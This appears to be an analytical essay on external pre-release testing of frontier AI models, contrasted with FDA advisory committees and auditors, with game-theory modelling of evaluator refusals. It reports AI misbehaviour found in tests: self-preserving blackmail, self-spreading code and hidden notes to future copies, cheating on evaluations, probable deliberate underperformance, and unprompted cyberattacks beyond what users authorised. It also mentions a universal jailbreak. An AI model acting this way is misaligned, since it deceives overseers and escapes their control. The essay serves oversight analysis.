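The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the outside testing of eight developers' 2025 models, relying partly on the companies' answers to a survey. The length of access given below for Anthropic comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

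| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Some, but unnamed | Three to five weeks |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
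| xAI, Grok-4 | Some, but unnamed | More than five weeks |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only three of the eight developers named anyone who had tested their model. This is close to the example where the evaluator skips half of the models, so a customer who noticed that nobody had endorsed Llama 4 would have learned very little about it. The public also doesn't know the names of the evaluators who got the longest access. At OpenAI, staff across the company were using the model before the outside testers finished.

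Even the named evaluators seldom endorse a model. They usually report what they found on one kind of risk, and the developer writes the overall conclusion. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 comes about as close to an endorsement as any recent card. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was still well below its human engineers at AI research, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

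When a deadline is short, outsiders can blame it for a missing conclusion instead of suspecting the model. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra, and Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators generally get days rather than weeks, often without seeing a model's internal workings. If a deadline prevents an evaluator from reaching a conclusion on 30% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones, a missing conclusion leaves the chance that a model is unsound unchanged at 10%. A developer that expects an unfavorable conclusion therefore has a reason to set a short deadline.

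### Apollo Research and two Claude models

Outside evaluators came closest to a plain "don't release this" in May 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or to its own staff. Apollo had tested that version for strategic deception and found more of it than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading code, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although these attempts probably wouldn't have worked outside the test.

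Anthropic itself disclosed Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Opus 4, in the system card it published on the day the model launched. Anthropic said that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, which its own testers had also noticed, and that later training had largely fixed the problem. Apollo had objected to a model that customers never got, so releasing the later version did not clearly override its advice. But the card included no similar verdict from Apollo on the finished model, so readers had to take Anthropic's word that the problem was largely fixed.

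TechCrunch reported Apollo's advice that day, but more attention went to a test in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. A week after the launch, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* said that much had been written about the blackmail and that the reality was more nuanced. Its author was by then using the model daily to write code. One programmer's enthusiasm doesn't show how customers in general reacted, but no reports emerged of a large customer leaving over Apollo's advice.

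In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had seen nothing egregious in its preliminary tests, but the model's output so often mentioned that it was probably being tested that Apollo didn't think its good behaviour was much evidence of how it would behave in real use. Apollo would have needed a long time to build better tests, and Anthropic released the model without them.

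Anthropic disclosed the decision in the system card, which also presented the company's own "comprehensive alignment assessment" (Anthropic, 2026). The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticised the card for treating Apollo's failure to get meaningful results as a minor procedural matter rather than a warning, and Anthropic for basing its judgement of the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down, but that the company had been right to release the model, and he recommended it to his readers for everyday use.

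He was probably right that Opus 4.6 was useful, and nothing in Apollo's statement suggested that it would write worse code. This is the problem with relying on customers to check releases, since a model can be useful to them even if an outside evaluator will not endorse it.

Apollo's reason for its silence is also harder to dismiss than SecureBio's short deadline, because the model's own behaviour caused the problem. Suppose that 10% of models are unsound, and that such behaviour prevents an assessment for 40% of unsound models and 10% of sound ones. A failed assessment then raises the chance that a model is unsound from 10% to 31%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and a sound but clever model might notice tests just as often as an unsound one, in which case we would learn nothing from the failure.

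### A number that METR would not stand behind

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview for a limited period and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported, so METR declined to give precise figures above that level. Reaching the limit of what the tasks can measure is a good reason to expect a very capable model, but not to call it unsafe.

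OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a stranger problem that June by cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
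| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |

METR said it didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It published this assessment on 26 June, before OpenAI released the model to the public, so customers and officials could have reacted in time.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below the "critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore didn't refuse to endorse the release, and OpenAI got the conclusion that mattered most for its launch even though METR's own measurement had failed. METR also told readers that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, and that the public should not rely on it as formal oversight.

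The headline of Transformer's article, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, was bad publicity for OpenAI, though the article also credited the company for describing the misbehaviour in its own system card. METR had been somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. Transformer was less reassured, because Apollo had found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The model might have noticed fewer tests or learned not to mention them.

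A month later, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) attributed the result to scoring methods. By then, OpenAI had released the model. In the earlier rule, *p* was fairly high, because reporters noticed, but *L* was small. A customer who wanted a coding assistant had learned that this one was good enough to make the test unreliable, and that nobody could tell exactly how good it was.

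### Safeguards that the UK institute could not confirm

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work. In spring 2026, its specialists found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a prompting method that bypassed the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It took them six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

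A configuration problem is an innocent cause, since it could happen with good safeguards or bad ones. But the institute had already broken an earlier version in less than a working day, so an outsider had good reason to want the second test. OpenAI's system card called the safeguards its "strongest set of safeguards to date", which could be true even if the jailbreak still worked.

The model was already on sale when the institute's findings appeared in the press. Both The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* put the model's hacking ability in the headline and mentioned the unconfirmed safeguards much further down. A developer might even welcome those headlines, because a model that is among the best at hacking is probably good at other programming too.

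A jailbreak did far more damage to Anthropic that June. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak three days after its release. Mowshowitz had thought it obvious that experts could jailbreak any model with enough effort, and he expected Fable to return within about two weeks. OpenAI had kept selling GPT-5.5 after a comparable discovery. The two jailbreaks may have differed in seriousness, but the main difference for the developers was that a government with power over Anthropic acted, while the British institute only published its findings.

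The institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra also reached the public late. It published them on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reported that, in the institute's simulations, Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. Also on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it exceeded what users had authorised, and credited its own tests for the decision. OpenAI may have seen the institute's results, which concerned a very similar weakness, before the public did, but nothing published shows that they influenced the decision.

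### The November 2026 models

In the second week of November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. The UK institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also acknowledged that the model suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. This made its behaviour in real use harder to predict, the same problem that had stopped Apollo in February.

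In the system card, METR was "uncertain" but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, pointed out that this answered the easier question for Anthropic. Anthropic's framework also has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of the company's progress, and Anthropic wrote in the card that it didn't believe the model did so. Its own best estimate of the speed-up was a factor of 1.88, and 32 of its 100 re-estimates were 2 or higher.

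METR had published a separate study of the same question on 5 November, a few days before the launch. After working with Anthropic's internal data from August to October, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work. She wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

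Outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a respectable reason, but the people who most need to check Anthropic's claim still can't.

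The day after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz thought the current model had met it too. He suspected that Anthropic might have weakened the model to stay below the threshold, since the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the one released. The evidence for that suspicion is thin. A developer could have many reasons to change a model before launch, and it would be strange to aim for an estimate of 1.88 with such wide error bars.

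METR's study may have pushed Anthropic to make the acknowledgement, but McCandlish had promised on 5 November to report soon on where the company stood against its framework. Investors can also sue a company that misdescribes its risks in such a filing, and suing over a system card is harder. Whatever the reason, Anthropic made the acknowledgement after the model went on sale.

Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that, in response to METR's study, many people who forecast AI progress had moved their predictions much closer, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In the same post, Mowshowitz compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on usefulness when he discussed whether readers should switch to it. Someone can believe that Anthropic is moving dangerously fast and still want the better model for a hard task.

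OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a week later, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. At least four outside groups had tested it, and their results conflicted. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. In hacking, the UK institute placed the model at the frontier, but the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

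Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought the model had probably noticed some of the tests and underperformed on them, whether deliberately or not. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in this model than in its predecessor. The evaluators may also have disagreed because they asked different questions. The conflict made little difference to the launch, because OpenAI was already treating the model as critical in hacking and high-risk in biology. In general, though, a developer is in an easier position with four evaluators who disagree than with one who refuses to endorse the model, because it can publish all four results and draw its own conclusion.

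After the launch, the UK institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute described its results as a minimum that the model could probably exceed. It had tested the model without the public version's guardrails, so an ordinary customer couldn't easily repeat the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling businesses to take old systems offline and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This advice left the businesses that might be attacked to deal with the risk, and OpenAI kept selling the model.

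### What evaluators change before a launch

No developer in these cases cancelled a launch because an evaluator withheld its endorsement, and there is no good evidence that customers left. But the visible cases may be unrepresentative, because a developer that takes an evaluator's criticism seriously repairs the model, and nobody sees a refusal.

Counting public refusals can understate evaluators' influence. Suppose that evaluators find serious faults in 20 of 100 models. The developers repair 17 and release the other three anyway, without suffering any consequences. The evaluators' findings led to repairs in 17 models, but the count would include only the three refusals that developers ignored.

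Some of these repairs are public. Anthropic kept training Opus 4 after Apollo's warning, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute broke them. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anybody can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI changed the method in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and turned them into an attack that worked about half the time. The center found the flaws after the release, so its work improved the product but did not protect the first users.

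These examples are evidence of influence, but all the known repairs were fairly easy to make. OpenAI could patch a security flaw or rerun an experiment without giving up a launch, and Anthropic had its own reasons to fix a model that obeyed harmful instructions. When a repair takes only a few days, *G* in the earlier rule is very small. A developer that willingly makes such repairs might still ignore an evaluator who wanted six more months.

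A developer that fears a public refusal can also avoid one without improving the model. It can offer four days of access, invite an evaluator who asks easier questions, or invite nobody. The public cannot tell these cases from one in which an evaluator helped repair the model, because each ends in a launch with no public objection. With Opus 4, Anthropic showed the difference by publishing Apollo's advice on the version it had held back. The repair would have been much easier to believe if Anthropic had also published Apollo's opinion of the version it released.

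## What happens when outside experts refuse in medicine and auditing?

AI evaluators have publicly refused too few times to calculate a rate, but medicine and auditing have longer records. In the United States, panels of outside experts have voted on hundreds of drugs, and for decades accountants have quit as auditors of listed companies or attached warnings to the companies' accounts. A drug panel can only advise, but a listed company needs an auditor to sign its accounts.

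### Votes the FDA can ignore

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. In hard cases it can convene an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, with some patient and industry representatives. The committee usually votes, almost always in public. A vote against a drug is advisory, so the FDA can approve the drug anyway.

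*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 for which records were available. At 219 of them, the committee voted on whether to approve a new drug.

| Committee's vote | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
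| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that committees later replaced with new ones. In six of those cases, the committee first voted against the drug and then for it, and the FDA approved all six. If they are included, 26 of the 66 drugs that a committee voted against (39%) eventually went on sale.

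A negative vote from an FDA advisory committee seems to delay approval more than block it. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies often used the extra time to collect more evidence, so many of the approvals after negative votes did not really override the committee. But the FDA seldom asked the committee about the new evidence.

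An earlier study seems to point the other way. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. The two studies differ partly because Zhang and colleagues stopped tracking FDA decisions after a year. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA turned down 48 new products that a committee had supported but later approved 29 of them.

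Advisers had more trouble getting the FDA to act on products already on sale. Zhang and colleagues counted 27 votes on safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals, and in 12 of them the FDA was more lenient than its advisers a year later. Daval and colleagues followed drugs for longer and found that the FDA had eventually done what the committee wanted in 23 of 26 cases, though patients were taking the drugs in the meantime.

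These figures don't measure how many decisions the advisers changed. Suppose the FDA's staff would have approved 20 of the 66 rejected drugs within a year without consulting a committee. The FDA approved only eight, so the negative votes stopped 12 approvals. If the staff would have approved just those eight anyway, the votes stopped none. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that advisers may persuade the FDA or may only predict its decision.

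Overriding a committee is sometimes the right decision. In 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted eight to five to delay a decision on the cancer drug selinexor until the results of a larger trial were available. The FDA approved the drug without waiting, and critics of the approval pointed to deaths among patients in the existing trial. The larger trial later succeeded, and the FDA widened the drug's approval.

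### The FDA stops asking

The FDA can also avoid a negative vote by not convening an advisory committee. Daval and colleagues found that committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reported a steeper fall in the share of newly approved drugs that a committee had reviewed first, from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. By December 2025, the current administration had cancelled "pretty much all the meetings", according to a researcher quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

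The decline in meetings also has innocent explanations, since meetings take a lot of work and an agency with clearer evidence needs less advice. But in 2021 the FDA bypassed a committee that had already disagreed with it. Its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised one without consulting them again.

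A 2007 law requires the FDA to give its reasons when it approves an entirely new kind of drug without consulting an advisory committee. Committee consultations declined anyway. The agency can explain why it didn't consult a committee much more easily than it can explain why it ignored a committee's advice.

The FDA could in principle keep holding the meetings but choose friendlier advisers, since it can appoint temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* examined 88 meetings, in which temporary members made up half of the participants. Their recommendations matched the FDA's eventual decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. Chance could easily explain that gap, so there is little sign that the agency was packing its committees, which it has no need to do when it can cancel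 a meeting.

### Aduhelm

The best-known override of an FDA committee concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. Its later analysis of more of the data suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial, but still showed no benefit in the other.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

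The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021 by a different route, "accelerated approval", which lets it rely on an early sign that a drug will probably help while the company runs another trial. The sign was that Aduhelm cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The committee had not voted on whether that was good enough, so the FDA could say that it had answered a different question. An AI company can similarly decide that a model falls outside the rule that would have required a review.

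Three members of the committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so these statistics come partly from someone with strong views on their most famous case. The FDA kept the approval, but in July it narrowed the recommended use to patients with mild disease, the only patients Biogen had tested the drug on.

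Biogen had priced its Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, at $56,000 a year. Most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, and treating a million patients at that price would have cost $56 billion a year. Some large hospitals refused to give the drug, and many doctors waited to see whether Medicare would pay for it. Biogen earned only about $3 million from Aduhelm in 2021, and at the end of that year it halved the price.

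In April 2022 Medicare announced it would pay for amyloid drugs with accelerated approval only for patients in approved clinical trials. Biogen dismantled most of its Aduhelm sales operation the next month, and in January 2024 it said it would abandon the drug.

Medicare stopped Aduhelm, not the advisers' resignations, and it's hard to say how far the advisers influenced Medicare. The agency that runs Medicare reviewed the trials itself and would have found the same conflicting results without a committee vote. It also had an obvious reason to worry about the drug's cost. The vote and the resignations probably made its decision easier to defend against patients' groups and Biogen, because no adviser had voted for the drug.

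In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a rare muscle disease in boys, after its advisers had voted against it. Brennan describes an uproar similar to the one over Aduhelm. Unlike Aduhelm, which an advisory committee had also opposed, eteplirsen kept its market. Some insurers resisted, but enough paid for its maker, Sarepta, to sell about $300 million of the drug in 2018. Eteplirsen was extremely expensive per patient, but few patients could take it, so no insurer faced anything like Medicare's potential bill for Aduhelm.

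Biogen also suffered much more than the FDA did, although the FDA made the decision. The agency faced an inspector general's review and a scathing congressional report, but it had no sales to lose. An AI developer both decides on the release and sells the model, so customers who refused to pay would be punishing the organisation that made the decision.

### An auditor's signature

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must publish yearly accounts, and an independent accounting firm must report on whether they are fairly presented. Investors and lenders rely on the report because they can't inspect the company's books themselves. A company without an auditor can't file its accounts properly. *Down for the Account*, a guide by the law firm Sidley for companies that lose their auditor, warns that these companies may break the exchange's listing rules and default on their debts.

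US rules also make it hard for a company to lose an auditor quietly. The company must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. Item 304 of Regulation S-K sets out what the report must include. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, another law firm's guide, explains that the company must say whether the auditor resigned, was dismissed or declined to stand again, and should avoid vague phrases such as "parted ways". The company must also say whether it and the auditor disagreed about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit.

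The company writes this account, but its former auditor can publicly contradict it, for example if the company describes a bitter dispute as a friendly parting. The company must ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the filing, and must publish that letter. According to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*, the letter is due at most ten business days after the filing. The auditor can decline to write one, but SEC (2008) staff guidance calls for the company to disclose that too.

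Under such rules, outsiders would learn far more about an AI evaluator's departure than under the "exit clause" that Charnock and colleagues discussed.

### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, which builds servers for AI, hired Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four largest accounting firms, to audit its accounts for the year ending in June 2024. In late July, during its first audit of the company, EY told the board's audit committee that it was worried about governance, transparency and financial controls. The board added a director, Susie Giordano, to investigate.

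EY resigned on 24 October, before Giordano had finished. It wrote in its letter that, because of new information, it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it. It was also "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", as NBC New York's *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns after raising concerns* reported.

Those phrases closely follow Item 304, though they sound like an outburst. The rule lists an auditor's loss of trust in management's statements, and its unwillingness to be associated with the accounts, among the events that a company must report. Investors could therefore recognise at once how serious the letter was. AI evaluators have no such agreed wording, so readers of a system card have to guess whether "we could not reach a conclusion" is a warning about the model or an admission that the evaluation fell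 short.

Super Micro disclosed the resignation on 30 October, the last day the rules allowed. Its shares fell $16.05 that day, or 33%, to $33.07, according to Associated Press' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. With about 585 million shares, the company lost more than $9 billion in market value. The overall market barely moved, so nearly all of the fall was due to news about the company.

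Super Micro's investors had already had bad news before EY's letter. In August, Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, had accused the company of accounting manipulation. Super Micro had then delayed its annual report, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a Justice Department inquiry. At a company with a spotless record, the same letter might have caused a smaller fall in the share price, because investors would have had less reason to believe the worst, or a larger one, because nobody would have been expecting it.

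Losing its auditor also affected Super Micro's borrowing. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* reports that a lender gave the company more time to produce audited accounts but required it to keep at least $150 million in cash. By mid-November the shares were below $20, partly because of a disappointing sales forecast.

Super Micro took less than four weeks to find a replacement auditor. On 18 November it hired BDO, a large firm outside the top four. Gerut (2024), in *Super Micro just hired a new auditor*, thought this might keep the company on the Nasdaq exchange.

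Two weeks later the company published Giordano's findings, and its shares jumped. Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024) presented the findings as the work of an independent special committee, of which she was the only member. Her lawyers, from Cooley, had spent more than 9,000 hours on the review, and her team had interviewed 68 people. She found no evidence of misconduct by management and concluded that the facts didn't support EY's resignation, but she recommended a new chief financial officer and a separate head of compliance.

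In February 2025 Super Micro filed the missing accounts without correcting any earlier ones. BDO reported that the newly filed accounts were fairly presented but found the company's financial controls inadequate. The shares closed at $51.11, according to CFO Dive, slightly above their price before EY's resignation became public.

On that evidence, EY seemed to have overreacted, until in March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China in breach of export law. The men allegedly sold the servers through a company in Southeast Asia and showed the manufacturer's auditors non-working dummies when they came to inspect the servers (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). A contractor pleaded guilty that October (Prior, 2026, *Super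 Micro Computer (NASDAQ*).

The charges don't prove EY was right. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which says the men broke its rules, and nothing public shows EY knew of the scheme. But EY had selected 11 export transactions for review, and Giordano had found no sign that anyone at the company was trying to evade export controls. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, the alleged sales began in 2024. If the charges are true, one of the company's directors was breaking export law around the time that EY stopped trusting its management and a 9,000-hour review cleared it.

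EY had said only that it couldn't rely on the people who supplied the information, not that the accounts were false, so BDO's later approval of the accounts doesn't contradict EY's statement. An AI evaluator could be in the same position if it found nothing wrong with a model but no longer believed what the developer told it about the tests.

### A warning in the accounts

Auditors can also sign the accounts and attach a warning. In a going-concern opinion, the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. The company still gets an audit report, so the opinion is closer to an evaluator's critical report than to a resignation.

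In *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (2010), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams studied reports from 1995 to 2006 and found that share prices fell when companies disclosed going concern opinions. Prices fell further when the opinion itself put the company in breach of a loan agreement. This is good evidence that the opinion caused some of the fall, beyond the effect of investors learning about the company's problems, because these agreements penalise the borrower specifically for what the auditor writes.

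Investors don't take in all of the bad news at once. In *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (2009), Asad Kausar, Richard Taffler and Christine Tan found that shares in companies with a first going-concern opinion did about 14% worse than expected over the following year. A chief executive who judged the harm by the first day's trading would badly underestimate it. The *L* in the earlier rule can keep growing after the news coverage ends.

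Most companies whose auditors warn that they may fail are still in business a year later, yet auditors keep issuing these warnings and lenders keep taking them seriously. An AI evaluator would probably find it harder to keep its readers' attention if it warned about ten models and nine of them then caused no trouble.

### Finding a more agreeable auditor

A company that expects a bad audit opinion may look for an auditor who will give it a better one. Researchers once doubted that this worked, because companies that changed auditors after a bad opinion usually got another from the new firm. Clive Lennox argued in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that the new opinion should instead be compared with what the old auditor would have written if the company had stayed, because companies that switch are often in serious trouble.

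Changing auditors can help troubled companies even if most of them get another bad opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 such companies switch and 70 get another bad opinion, but 85 would have got one from their old auditor. Switching has then reduced the number of bad opinions by 15. Lennox used data on British listed companies to estimate the opinions each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching. He found that both the companies that switched and those that stayed would have received bad opinions more often than they did. They were apparently choosing, with some success, whichever auditor was less likely to give them a bad opinion.

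The method depends on how well a statistical model can predict an audit opinion that was never issued. The auditors may also have differed in competence, not just leniency, and a company that left an overcautious auditor for a better one would look the same in the data as a company that switched to a more lenient auditor.

Choosing an evaluator in this way would do even more damage if refusals stayed private. The evaluator in the earlier example endorsed 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones, so a model it endorses has only about a 2% chance of being unsound. Suppose a developer can privately ask five such evaluators, each judging independently, and publish the first endorsement it gets. An unsound model then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one endorsement, and a sound model is almost certain to get one. The chance that an endorsed model is unsound rises to about 7%,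 not much better than the 10% for an untested model.

Five real evaluators would often notice the same fault, so the true figure would be lower. But a disclosure rule like the one for auditors would at least let customers see that four evaluators had refused before the fifth agreed.

### What AI evaluation has

| | FDA committee | Company auditor | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision-maker need its approval? | No | Yes, for the yearly accounts | No |
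| Must the public learn of a refusal? | Yes, if the committee meets | Yes, within four business days of a resignation | No |
| Can the decision-maker do without it? | Yes, by not calling a meeting | Only by finding another auditor | Yes |
| Who acts on a refusal? | Sometimes insurers | Exchanges, lenders and investors | Occasionally a government |

AI developers don't need an evaluator's signature to release a model, and the yearly audit that Illinois will require doesn't change that. Because Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, it must tell the public within four business days if its accountants resign, and it must ask the accountants to confirm what it said. No such rule applies if METR quits while testing Anthropic's next model.

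Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for deception or for help with biological weapons, so a developer that lost METR or Apollo would struggle to find an equally capable replacement. But this scarcity gives evaluators little power while developers can release models without them. Super Micro needed BDO urgently because it couldn't file its accounts without an auditor, whereas OpenAI could have launched Astra without replacing SecureBio.

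Of the four features, AI evaluators most lack somebody who will reliably act on a refusal. The US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline because of a jailbreak, not because an evaluator had withheld an endorsement. Private companies could copy the loan agreements without waiting for a law. A bank that buys access to a model could reserve the right in its contract to stop paying if a named evaluator withdraws, and an insurer could charge more to cover a model that nobody has endorsed. A developer might worry more about one large customer with such a clause than about a week of bad headlines.

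A required signature would be the most powerful of these features, but also the riskiest to introduce now. Accountants work to detailed standards that took decades to develop, so an auditor who refuses to sign can usually point to the standard the company failed to meet. Apollo had no settled standard to apply when it couldn't assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model kept recognising the tests. A signature rule would have kept the model off the market until somebody invented a better test, even if the model was safe. It would also have put Apollo under great pressure to sign.

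## Can an outside evaluator afford to refuse in public?

Ernst & Young could afford to lose Super Micro because it had thousands of other clients. METR and Apollo Research can study only a few frontier developers, and each of those developers decides whether to give them access again. The threat of a public refusal can deter a developer only if the developer believes the evaluator would carry it out.

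### Working backwards

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model and tells the developer that it will publicly refuse to endorse the model unless the developer delays the release. Game theorists test such a threat by starting from the last decision and working backwards. If the developer ignores the threat and releases the model, the last decision is whether the evaluator speaks or stays silent. Speaking would earn it a reputation for honesty, which it values at 5, but the developer would then end its access, which it values at 8. Speaking would therefore leave it 3 worse off than silence, so it stays silent. The developer can work this out in advance and ignores the threat, even if the evaluator made it sincerely.

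Now suppose that before starting work the evaluator promised always to publish its conclusions, and that it would lose 6 by breaking the promise because readers would stop trusting its reports. It would now lose 6 by staying silent and only 3 by speaking, so it would speak. If an immediate release is worth 10 to the developer and a public refusal would do it 15 of damage, the developer delays, and the evaluator keeps its access without having to refuse. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by limiting their own choices in this way. But if the release is worth 20, the developer goes ahead, and the evaluator ends up 3 worse off because it keeps its promise.

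Fairly small changes to these invented numbers can change what the evaluator does.

| Situation | Result of speaking | Result of silence | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 5 − 8 = −3 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Promise to publish | −3 | −6 | Speaks |
| Promise, but the developer also pays it fees worth 4 | 5 − 8 − 4 = −7 | −6 | Stays silent |
| Promise, but only a 50% chance that anybody notices a broken one | −3 | −3 | Could do either |
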